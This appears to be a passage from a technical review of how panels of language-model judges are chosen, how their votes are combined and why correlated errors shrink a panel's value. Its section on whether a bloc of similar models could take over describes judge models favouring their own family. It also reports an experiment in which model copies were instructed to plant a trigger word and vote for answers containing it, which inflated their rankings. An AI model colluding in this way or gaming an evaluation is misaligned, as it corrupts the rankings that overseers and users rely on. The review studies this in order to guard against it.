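The first condition, competence, is hard to meet on some subjective tasks. The judges that *Beyond Correctness* tested on creative writing averaged 53.9% accuracy, and a majority vote would need about 250 independent judges this accurate to reach 90%. Judges that are wrong more often than right do worse together than alone. For example, if most judges prefer the longer story and readers prefer the shorter one, a majority vote is more likely than a single judge to pick the longer story.

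The second condition, independence, means that one judge's mistake on an item doesn't change the probability that another judge will make it too. If nine judges always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only as often as any one of them.

The theorem also requires a definition of the "right" answer. If 60 of 100 readers think Sarah should involve her parents, a builder can call that the right choice and apply the theorem. The theorem doesn't help a builder who wants to know how many readers favor each choice.

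### The council's simulations

Zhao and colleagues used the votes from their 20-model council to estimate how much each extra judge adds. They drew random councils of one to 19 judges and random test sets of 10 to 100 dilemmas, repeating the draw 100 times for each combination of sizes. They measured separability and how far a model's rank typically moved from one draw to the next.

Both measures improved with more judges and more dilemmas, but the gains became small beyond about nine judges and 50 dilemmas. Adding a dilemma helped more than adding a judge in very short tests, but the reverse was true once a test had 20 to 30 dilemmas. However, an extra judge also requires more comparisons. In a test with nine judges and 50 dilemmas, a tenth judge has to make 50 new comparisons for each contestant, while a 51st dilemma requires only nine.

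The researchers also added fake judges that voted at random. Larger councils withstood them better, even when the proportion of fake judges stayed the same. Random votes are the easiest kind of bad vote to withstand, because they favour no model. If a fifth of the votes are random, a model that would have scored 60 scores 58 and one that would have scored 40 scores 42, so their order doesn't change. But if a fifth of the judges always prefer numbered lists, they push the ranking in the same direction on every dilemma, and a longer test won't remove the effect. The simulations didn't include judges with a consistent bias like this.

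Zhao and colleagues also compared the full council with smaller panels that they picked by hand:

| Judges | Separability | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest models | 71% | 0.88 |
| The "top-4" panel | 79% | 0.88 |
| All 20 models | 90.5% | 0.92 |

The human ranking covered only nine models, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.92 is no bigger than the effect of two extra swaps of adjacent models. Four judges matched the human ranking about as well as 20 did, at a fifth of the cost.

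The full council's lead in separability is larger, but it partly reflects how the researchers counted votes. The 90.5% figure comes from pooling every vote, which treats 20 opinions on one comparison as 20 separate pieces of evidence. With one majority vote per comparison, separability fell to 73.7%, the same as Mistral Large alone. A majority vote discards some information, so 73.7% may be too low. But if the judges share mistakes, pooling their votes makes the confidence intervals too narrow, and 90.5% is too high.

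### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. The panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether the first of two statements implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

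The next step was to correlate the judges' mistakes. The correlation is 0 if two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. On MNLI, it averaged 0.391 across all pairs of judges. A formula from survey statistics converts this into effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When k judges make independent errors, the variance of their average error is one judge's variance divided by k. If their errors have an average correlation of r, that variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1) × r, so the panel is equivalent to only k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent judges. Kohli's panel of nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.391, is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

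At the same average correlation, extra judges soon add very little:

| Judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.37 | 2.56 |

The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. The overlap also shows in the raw results. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. A unanimous panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

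Kohli also compared the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and with a simulation in which the same judges erred independently. The comparison included RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers:

| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
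| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge beat the panel on three datasets and practically tied with it on the fourth. On MNLI, Kohli found that removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points.

Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent similar mistakes. The three pairs with the most similar mistakes were all models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. Kohli also tried a panel of seven judges, using only the best model from each company. It was worth 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 average for panels of seven drawn from the nine judges. The strongest models tended to fail on the same hard items.

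Asking the judges to reason before answering made them more alike. The average correlation on MNLI rose to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Reasoning often helps a single judge choose between two answers, but anyone adding it to a panel should check whether the judges have started to make the same mistakes.

### How far the objection reaches

As in the council study, nobody could have picked the best judge without human labels for the task. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI. If a builder had chosen Claude for its SNLI result, it would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the panel and 67.5% for the average judge.

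In the 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, the panel beat all three of its members on two of the three question sets. Kohli argues that the newer findings don't contradict that study because it compared its panel with the average judge, but it also reported every member's result. How evenly matched the judges were may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Verga's three judges were about equally good on Natural Questions, with kappas from 0.726 to 0.749, so weaker judges weren't outvoting a much stronger one. Kohli's best judge was 6.5 points more accurate on SNLI than the whole panel.

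Another objection is that scoring judges against the majority label counts some minority opinions as mistakes. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. Across all 51, an average of 35% of people had given the same answer as the panel.

Kohli's comparison with people supports this. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn at random from the 100 labels, were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Although people answered independently, several of them will miss the majority label together on items that divide people. The models' figures of about two should therefore be compared with four to six, not nine or ten. The models still did much worse than people, and ambiguity can't explain the whole gap. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 effective votes.

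Kohli also warns that the overlap may differ on open-ended tasks. The council's agreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much its judges' mistakes overlap, because two judges who choose the same reply from a pair either both match the human majority or both miss it. On the most likely reading of the paper, the council's judges agreed with one another 56.4% of the time. If each reply was about equally likely to win, the correlation between judges was about 0.13, and the 20 judges were equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.13), or about six, independent votes.

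Six effective votes are better than two, but much of the council's disagreement was noise. The average judge changed its preference in about half of the comparisons when the replies swapped places. A judge that chose at random would also lower the average correlation and so raise the number of effective votes. That number is useful only alongside a measure of how often the judges are right.

### A varied panel can still be far from people

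In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three collections of language-inference items. They compared the judges' answers with the full spread of human labels instead of the majority label, and measured both how close the panel came to people and how varied it was.

To see how closeness works, suppose again that 60% of readers prefer reply A to Sarah and 40% prefer B. A single reader chosen at random gives a very poor estimate of this split, because one person's answer can only be 100% A or 100% B. Larger samples come closer. For m readers, the average squared error, added up over both replies, is 0.48/m. The same measure can express a panel of judges as a number of people:

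- If 80% of the judges choose A, the error is (0.8 − 0.6)² + (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.08. Since 0.48 / 0.08 = 6, the panel does as well as six readers.
- If all the judges choose A, the error is 0.32, and the panel does only as well as 1.5 readers. This is true of five judges and of 500.

The researchers measured a panel's variety by how many different ways its judges departed from the human answers across all the items. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would show as much variety.

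| Dataset | Variety of 32 judges, in people | Closeness of 32 judges, in people |
|---|---|---|
| Three language-inference datasets | 4.2 to 6.5 | 2.3 to 3.75 |
| Toxic comments | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The variety figures are higher because they leave out how large the judges' errors are and whether they cancel out. One judge might be too cautious in dilemmas about family, another in dilemmas about work and a third in dilemmas about friendship. This panel is varied because its judges fail on different items, but its combined verdicts are still too cautious because all the errors lean the same way. Variety helps a panel match people only if some judges err in the opposite direction from others on the same items.

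The toxicity dataset is the closest of the four to a subjective task, because readers disagree about what is offensive. It has 1,000 online comments, each labelled by at least 50 people. The 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as one or two randomly chosen people would. Some members of this panel differed from those of the other panel, so the task may not be the only reason for the low figure.

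Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number would raise closeness on the language-inference datasets only to between 2.4 and 4.0 people.

Better selection helped more. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges on each dataset and tried every way of replacing one or two of them. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was 25% to 56% more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. These panels replaced judges ranked between first and sixth for accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. Several of the top judges made the same mistakes, so one or two could be replaced without making the panel less accurate.

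These panels also came 11% to 33% closer to people. On the toxic comments, replacing two judges raised a panel of five from the equivalent of 1.18 people to 1.52, slightly above the 1.49 for all 32 judges. However, the researchers chose the panels and tested them on the same items, and at size five they had 3,645 candidate panels to choose from. A gain of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000 and could easily be luck. The gains in variety are much larger, but they may also shrink on new items.

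### New models, new prompts and debate

An easy way to enlarge a panel is to run the same model with several prompts. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon in *SynthAVE*. Their judges checked whether a product description supported a claim about the product, such as its colour or material. They ran seven models from seven different companies with three prompts each, making 21 judges.

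The average correlation between mistakes was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Each family had only one model, so 0.53 is the correlation between the same model's mistakes under different prompts. Kohli's panel included different models from the same company, and their mistakes correlated at about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The two studies used different tasks, but together they suggest that changing the prompt makes mistakes less independent than changing the model does, and that choosing a model from another company makes them only slightly more independent.

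Three models with one prompt each were also more accurate on average than one model with three prompts (91.8% against 89.9%). Together, all 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 effective votes.

Even so, the full panel was right 95% of the time and beat the best single judge, which reached 92.1%. The test favoured the panel, though, which weakens the apparent contradiction with Kohli. A program had generated each item with an intended label, and if the panel's majority agreed with that label, the researchers accepted it as correct without a human check. This happened for 88.9% of the items. The panel was right on all of these by definition, while a single judge could still be wrong. An expert labelled the other 1,416 items and agreed with the panel on 786 (56%). An audit of 400 accepted labels found 3% to be wrong, so most were sound, but the panel's lead of about three points is no larger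 than that error rate.

Feng and colleagues tested whether panels are more consistent than their members. They built one panel from three strong judges and another from three weaker ones, then measured how often the verdict changed when two answers swapped places:

| | Best member, easy set | Panel, easy set | Best member, hard set | Panel, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judges | 7.2% | 6.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
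| Weaker judges | 13.3% | 11.6% | 41.5% | 40.0% |

Both panels were a little more consistent than their best member. The panel of three weak judges was still far less consistent than the best strong judge alone. These figures don't show whether the panels' verdicts were closer to people's.

The researchers also had several copies of one model debate before giving a verdict, each with a role such as critic or psychologist. This usually made the verdicts less stable. With a small Qwen model, the share of unstable verdicts on the easy set rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. A larger Qwen model became less stable on the easy set but more stable on the hard one. Debate also lets one judge's mistake spread to the others, which undermines the independence that a panel needs. Separate votes take less computation and are easier to check.

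### Choosing judges item by item

A judge can be good at one kind of item and poor at another. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Jury-on-Demand, which picks a new panel for every item. The researchers, at the bank Wells Fargo, started with ten judges and a set of texts that people had already scored. For each judge, they trained a small program to predict from features of the text, such as its length, topic and reading difficulty, whether the judge's score would be close to the human one. For a new item, the method selects the judges whose scores are most likely to be close to a human's and gives the most reliable ones more weight.

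On one task, scoring how well an answer was supported by its source documents, Jury-on-Demand, which chooses judges for each item, had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human scores. The best single judge reached 0.63, and a plain average of all ten judges reached 0.58. Fixed weights fitted to the same kind of human data reached 0.65, so choosing judges for each item added only 0.03. Panels of about five to eight judges worked best in the two tasks where the researchers varied panel size.

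The study also shows why a fixed choice of judge is risky. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a summary was supported by its source, but one of the worst at judging whether it was complete. In the document task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, and the method learned to avoid using it for long answers.

For replies to Sarah, such a method might learn that one judge is unreliable on long replies or on family conflicts. It would need many human scores, and what it learned in the study carried over only partly to new subjects.

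### Letting judges take turns

A panel can cost no more than a single judge if its judges take turns, as in CyclicJudge, instead of all marking every item. With five judges and 100 dilemmas, each judge would compare all the contestants on 20 of the dilemmas, which would cut the panel's cost to a fifth.

Suppose one judge tends to score a contestant five points too high and another five points too low. These errors cancel out whether both judges score every dilemma or each scores half. The same judge has to score every contestant on a given dilemma, or some contestants will get more lenient judges than others.

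When judges take turns, the result is noisier because each dilemma gets only one opinion. But each dilemma also needs fewer judgements, so a builder with plenty of dilemmas can run a longer test. With 500 judgements per contestant, five judges can all mark 100 dilemmas, or they can take turns on 500. Each judge does the same amount of work either way, but the longer test depends less on which dilemmas it happens to include. Taking turns doesn't remove a bias that all five judges share. It also hides their disagreements, so all five should still mark some of the same dilemmas.

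### A procedure for choosing a panel

The following steps suit a benchmark that compares replies to dilemmas:

1. Collect human choices on 300 pairs of real replies, with ten people for each pair. At three minutes a choice and €9 an hour, this costs €1,350. Set 100 pairs aside for the final check.
2. Run about 12 candidate models on the other 200 pairs, in both orders and with the prompt that the benchmark will use. Include different companies and some models that are not at the top of the usual rankings. Leave out models that are closely related to the contestants where possible, since they may favour them.
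3. Drop any judge that matches the human majority less than 57% of the time. With 200 pairs, a lower result could easily come from guessing. If few judges pass, use people instead.
4. Try every panel of three and of five. Twelve candidates form 220 panels of three and 792 of five, and a computer can compare them all using the verdicts already collected. If the benchmark is meant to represent the majority's preference, choose the panel that matches it most often. If it is meant to show how opinion divides, choose the panel with the smallest squared error from the human percentages.
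5. Compare the chosen panel with the best single judge on the 100 pairs set aside. The margin of error is nearly ten points, so this will reveal only a large difference. If the single judge does clearly better, use it alone.
6. Spend any remaining money on more dilemmas before adding a sixth judge, and let the judges take turns if the budget is tight.

Most of these steps require human labels. Without them, the safest choice is about five capable models from different companies, each with one prompt.

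## Turning many votes into one ranking

After a panel votes, its builder has to combine thousands of verdicts into one ranking of models. The counting rule can change which model ranks first, and it has an even larger effect on how certain the ranking looks. Some researchers also give better judges more votes, which requires a way to identify them.

### Three ways to count the same votes

Zhao and colleagues counted the votes of their 20-model council in three ways:

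- Majority vote: the most common of the four possible verdicts becomes the result of the comparison.
- Rounded mean: "much better" counts as 2, "slightly better" as 1, "slightly worse" as −1 and "much worse" as −2. The average, rounded to a whole number, becomes the result.
- Every vote: each judge's verdict enters the ranking as a separate result. The council's main ranking uses this rule.

Suppose five judges compare model X with the reference model on four dilemmas. As in the council, a strong verdict counts as three wins.

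| Dilemma | Votes on X | Majority vote | Rounded mean | Every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, −2, −2 | X wins | −0.2, a tie | X 3, reference 6 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | X wins | 0.6, X wins | X 4, reference 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | X wins | 0.2, a tie | X 3, reference 2 |
| 4 | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | Reference wins | −1, reference wins | X 0, reference 5 |
| X's win rate | | 75% | 50% | 42% |

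The same 20 votes make X better than the reference, equal to it or worse. (The council's scale has no zero, so the example treats an average that rounds to zero as a tie.)

Majority vote ignores the size of the majority and how strongly the minority objects. Rounding the mean vote turns many clear majorities into ties. If 20 judges each have a slight preference and split 14 to 6, the mean is 0.4, which rounds to zero, a tie. Counting every vote separately preserves the margins, but two strong objections can then outweigh three mild approvals.

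The council's majority vote takes the most common verdict, so it can also pick the minority's choice. If three of seven judges call X slightly worse, two call it slightly better and two call it much better, X loses with a verdict of "slightly worse", although four judges preferred it.

### Where the 90.5% comes from

The counting rule made a large difference to separability, the share of the 190 pairs of models with confidence intervals that don't overlap:

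| | Separability | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 53.3% | about 101 |
| Mistral Large, the most decisive judge | 73.7% | 140 |
| Council, majority vote | 73.7% | 140 |
| Council, rounded mean | 74.7% | 142 |
| Council, every vote | 90.5% | 172 |

One judge gives each model 200 verdicts, while the pooled council gives it 4,000. If the verdicts were independent, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% would fall from 6.9 points to 1.5. The council's published margins are about this size. GPT-4o's, for example, extends from 1.2 points below its score to 1.7 above.

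But the verdicts aren't independent. Copying one judge's votes 19 times would add no information, yet the same calculation would shrink every interval to less than a quarter of its width.

The published scores allow a rough test of how much this matters. The table keeps each model's score and widens its interval to match the number of independent judges that the 20 might be worth:

| The 20 judges are worth | Intervals widen by a factor of | Pairs separated | Separability |
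|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent judges | 1 | 172 | 90.5% |
| 5 | 2 | about 150 | 79% |
| 2 | 3.2 | about 126 | 66% |
| 1 | 4.5 | about 107 | 56% |

The figure in the last row is close to the average judge's 53.3%, so nearly all of the pooled council's advantage over an average member comes from having 20 times as many votes. The more the judges repeat one another, the less of that advantage is real. If their votes are equivalent to about six independent votes, as their rate of agreement suggests, separability is around 80%.

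Majority vote has no such advantage, because it gives each model 200 results, the same number as a single judge. It still separated far more pairs than the average judge. Its verdicts stayed the same 75.3% of the time when the two replies were swapped, compared with 49.2% for the average judge, and its scores spanned 77 points, compared with 56. Combining the judges clearly removed some noise, but Mistral Large alone separated as many pairs. A builder could have identified Mistral Large without human labels, since separability depends only on the judges' votes.

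### Resampling dilemmas instead of votes

The council's intervals come from bootstrapping. Each round draws a new set of results at random from the original ones, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates the models' scores and ranking. The middle 95% of a model's scores across all rounds forms its interval. Zhao and colleagues took this method, with 100 rounds, from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Arena-Hard resamples individual comparisons, as Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Zhao and colleagues don't say what they resampled, but the width of their intervals is consistent with resampling single votes.

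A dilemma is a better unit than a single vote, because votes on the same dilemma are not independent. Each contestant's reply to Leah's story received 40 votes, from 20 judges who each voted twice, once for each order of presentation. If the story suits GPT-4o, many of those votes will favour GPT-4o for that reason, and they might all have gone the other way with another story.

If each pair of the 40 votes had a correlation of even 0.1, a model's 4,000 votes would be equivalent to 4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 816, independent votes. The margin of error would then grow from 1.5 points to 3.4, and the intervals of the top two models, Qwen-1.5-110B and GPT-4o, would overlap.

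A program can avoid the problem by drawing 100 dilemmas with replacement and keeping all the votes on each one, so that copying a judge 19 times changes nothing. Other benchmarks already work this way. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, resamples whole papers because each one appears in many comparisons, and warns that treating the comparisons as independent would overstate precision. *TerraBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data about the Earth, resamples whole tasks and doesn't count the steps within a task as separate evidence. It uses 2,000 rounds of resampling. With 100 rounds, each end of a 95% interval would depend on the two or three most extreme results.

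*TerraBench* also resamples the difference between two models on the same tasks, which is a better test than checking whether their intervals overlap. If two models have equal and independent errors, their scores must differ by about 3.9 standard errors for their 95% intervals not to overlap, but a difference of 2.8 is enough to be significant at the 5% level. When models answer the same dilemmas, the choice of dilemmas also affects their scores in some of the same ways, and these shared effects cancel out in the difference. Resampling the council's dilemmas would probably widen the intervals, but comparing differences would distinguish some of the pairs whose intervals then overlapped. The council's votes are public, so anyone can run this analysis.

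Zhao and colleagues' simulations of smaller councils drew both judges and whole dilemmas at random. Resampling both shows whether a similar panel would give the same ranking on new dilemmas, while resampling dilemmas alone shows this only for these 20 judges.

### A confident ranking can be wrong

Separability doesn't measure whether a ranking is right. Li, Chiang and colleagues, who introduced it, say no single measure is enough and pair it with two others that compare a benchmark's results with human judgments.

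The first measure, confidence agreement, gives a pair of models 1 point if the benchmark and the human ranking both separate them confidently in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either doesn't separate them confidently. Measured against Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard averaged 0.91 and MT-Bench 0.27, a much larger gap than between their Spearman correlations with the Arena, which were 0.93 and 0.90.

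The second, the Brier score, penalises confident mistakes. Suppose one benchmark gives model X a 60% chance of beating Y and another gives it 90%. If X is better, the penalties are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.1² = 0.01. If Y is better, they are 0.36 and 0.81. Both benchmarks rank X above Y, so a rank correlation doesn't distinguish between them.

A precise ranking may also fit some users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes can systematically misrepresent people with different preferences. Suppose 60% of users want warmth and prefer model X to model Y 80% of the time, while the other 40% want practical advice and prefer Y 90% of the time. X wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52% of all comparisons. Even with enough votes to make the ranking precise, X will rank first although 40% of users usually prefer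 Y. A separate ranking for each group can correct this.

### Giving some judges more weight

All three of the council's rules give a poor judge as many votes as a good one. Zhao and colleagues describe two earlier peer-review schemes that tried to avoid this. PRD (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) lets models discuss their evaluations and gives more capable models more voting weight. PRE (Chu and colleagues, 2024) selects a small group of reviewers and has a "chair" model combine their evaluations.

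EigenBench, the test of values by Chang and colleagues, derives the weights from the votes themselves:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of criteria for judging the answers. The one for kindness has eight. One of them favours answers that show real care over a performance of concern.
2. Two models answer a question, usually from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They don't know the criteria, or that anyone will judge their answers.
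3. A third model receives the constitution and both answers, but not the authors' names. It reflects on each answer separately, then picks a winner or declares a tie. It repeats the comparison in the other order, and two opposite verdicts become a tie.
4. A program fits two lists of numbers to the verdicts. A judge's "lens" (u) gives its weight on each hidden aspect of the constitution, and a model's "disposition" (v) gives how strongly its answers show each aspect. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives u·v, and the model's strength in that judge's eyes is e^(u·v).
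5. The program uses these strengths to estimate how often each judge would pick each model's answer as the best of all. The results form a "trust matrix", T, with one row for each judge.
6. The final scores, t, satisfy t = tT. A model's score is the trust it receives from all the judges, weighted by those judges' own scores.

The lenses let judges read the same criterion differently. Suppose the two hidden aspects are warmth and respect for privacy, and J's disposition is (2, 0) and K's is (0, 1). A judge with the lens (1, 0) counts only warmth. It sees strengths of e² ≈ 7.4 for J and e⁰ = 1 for K, so, ties aside, it picks J 88% of the time. A judge with the lens (0, 1) counts only respect for privacy. It sees strengths of 1 for J and 2.7 for K, and picks J 27% of the time.

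The equation t = tT looks circular, but repeated multiplication solves it. Take three models with this trust matrix:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

At the start, every judge has a third of the vote. In each round, the scores from the last round become the new weights:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
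| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Round 1 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.167 |
| Round 2 | 0.450 | 0.367 | 0.183 |
| Round 3 | 0.445 | 0.373 | 0.182 |

A's score in round 2, for example, is 0.400 × 0.5 + 0.433 × 0.5 + 0.167 × 0.2 = 0.450. The scores hardly change after round 3. In round 1 all votes count equally, and B wins because C strongly supports it. But the judges all rate C low, so its vote shrinks to about a sixth of the total and A overtakes B. This corrects the ranking if C is a poor judge, but if C judges well despite giving poor answers, the weighting has reduced the influence of the only judge that was right.

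### What EigenBench's tests show

Chang and colleagues ran the method on eight models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used three constitutions (kindness, conservatism and deep ecology), each with about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 questions. When a judge gives a verdict on each criterion, the method can count each verdict as a separate comparison, even though they all come from one reading of the same two answers. As with the council, resampling whole questions would give intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

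Gemini 2.5 Pro came first for kindness with a rating of 1551, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 1435. Under the rating formula, 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(8t), where t is a model's share of the vote, these ratings correspond to about 17% for Gemini and about 9% for Llama. An equal share would be 12.5%. Weights this close to equal can change the order of models with similar ratings but not much else. The choice of questions mattered more. In a test with five models, Grok 4 was fourth for kindness on the AskReddit questions, with 1468, and second on prompts from another collection, with 1559.

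The researchers compared the model judges with seven people, including some of themselves, who each applied the kindness criteria to answers to about 50 questions. They then calculated each person's and each model's trust scores for the eight contestants. They measured the distance between two sets of scores by adding up the differences, so the distance ranges from 0 for identical scores to at most 2. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers concluded that models approximate people about as closely as people approximate one another.

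The average distance between people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, the average rises to 0.37, so the models were closer to people than people were to one another. At least some of that difference comes from noise. Each person gave only about 400 verdicts, far fewer than each model, and the extra noise increases the distance between two people more than the distance between a person and a model. The check also compares single models with single people, so it doesn't test whether the weighting helps.

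A second test used GPQA, a set of 448 hard science questions with known answers. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's choices without the answer key. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of adjacent models away from the true order. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.77, which would be extremely unlikely by chance.

Most of this success came from distinguishing strong models from weak ones. Eleven of the 12 reversed pairs are among the nine best models, which form only 36 pairs, so Kendall's tau within that group is 0.39. Kimi K2, third on the real test, came eighth in the ranking produced by the votes. The weights again differed only mildly, and the researchers don't report an equal-vote ranking, which would show what the weighting added.

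Science questions may also suit peer judgement unusually well. Models that answer correctly all choose the same option, while wrong answers are spread over the others, so agreement is evidence that an answer is correct. But agreement that one reply to Sarah is kinder may reflect only a shared preference.

### Whether better behaviour means better judgement

EigenBench assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also a better judge of whether other models fit it. Chang and colleagues accept that this depends on the trait. They think kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech.

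In the Language Model Council, models' scores for advice were almost unrelated to their records as judges, which gives little support to the premise that better contestants make better judges. An equal vote would have given each of the 20 judges a 5% share. If votes had instead been weighted in proportion to Bradley-Terry strength as a contestant, Qwen-1.5-32B, the least decisive and least consistent judge, would have held about 6.6% of the vote and Mistral Large only 3.4%.

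### Could a bloc of similar models take over?

Weighted voting can reinforce favouritism, because a group of models that trust one another raise their own scores and then vote with more weight. Suppose four of ten models belong to one family, all ten are equally good, and the six outsiders give the family its fair 40% of their trust. The family's total score depends on how much of their trust its members keep within it:

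| Trust the family keeps | Family's score, equal votes | Family's score, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (no favouritism) | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 48% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% | 67% |

In the last row, each family member scores three times as much as an equally good outsider.

Chang and colleagues tested an extreme version of this. They told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to slip the word "plebeian" into their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it, then added one to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary models. The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, even though the copies didn't always follow their instructions. The order of the three ordinary models hardly changed. The researchers expect that with a more forceful prompt, the copies would dominate the ranking once they formed a majority.

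Two related models did not cause this problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku joined a group that included Claude 4 Sonnet, Sonnet's kindness rating rose from 1530 to 1543, but Haiku's own rating was slightly lower with Sonnet in the group than without it. Related models form a bloc only if there are enough of them and they favour each other, so the risk is greater in a benchmark with four or five models from one company.

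A builder can cap the total weight of each company's models. EigenBench can also give people a fixed share of the vote. In the example above, if people hold 20% of the vote and give the family its fair 40%, the family's score falls from 67% to 59%, though favouritism still inflates it.

### Modelling what the judges have in common

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for the causes of mistakes that judges share rather than for better judges. They assume that each judge's score depends on the answer's quality and on other features, such as length or formatting, that sway several judges at once.

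CARE combines the judges' scores without human labels. It uses the correlations between the scores to separate links between a few particular judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and gives more weight to judges whose scores follow it closely. On a set of peer reviews, the first of the remaining factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so it probably reflected a preference for longer reviews.

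The researchers tested CARE on 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest improvement over majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, but a plain average achieved most of that, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than the average's. CARE was also less affected by decorative changes to answers. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), a paper by another team, had used GPT-4 to add emojis or formatting to existing answers. These changes shifted the judges' average score by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, and CARE's score by 0.38.

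The results on choices between answers were less even. CARE has one version for numerical scores and another for categories:

| Dataset | Majority vote | CARE, version for scores | CARE, version for categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| SHP (Reddit replies) | 62.6% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

On SHP, one version scored seven points higher than majority vote, while the other scored eight points lower. Knowing which to trust requires some human labels.

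The assumption that the strongest shared factor is quality is also weakest on subjective tasks. Suppose replies to Sarah vary equally in quality and length, but most judges respond twice as strongly to length as to quality. Length then causes four times as much of the variation in their scores as quality does, and CARE would mislabel length as quality. If all the judges respond to length and quality in the same proportion, no calculation on their scores alone can separate the two. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when the assumption is in doubt.

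### How much clever counting can recover

Kohli tested three other ways of combining votes on the panel of nine judges that was worth about two effective votes. The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, doesn't require known correct answers. It takes the majority's answers as a first guess, estimates from them how often each judge errs, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats. The second method weights judges by their accuracy, and the third also gives less weight to judges whose mistakes overlap. Both require known correct answers to set the weights.

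| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from overlapping mistakes | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Independent judges would have reached between 91.7% and 99.5%. The best result from the first two alternatives came from Dawid-Skene, which closed 0.8 points of the 7.6-point gap on AlphaNLI, or about 11%. The method based on overlapping mistakes closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI, and Kohli considers it unstable. The best single judge beat every method on three of the four datasets.

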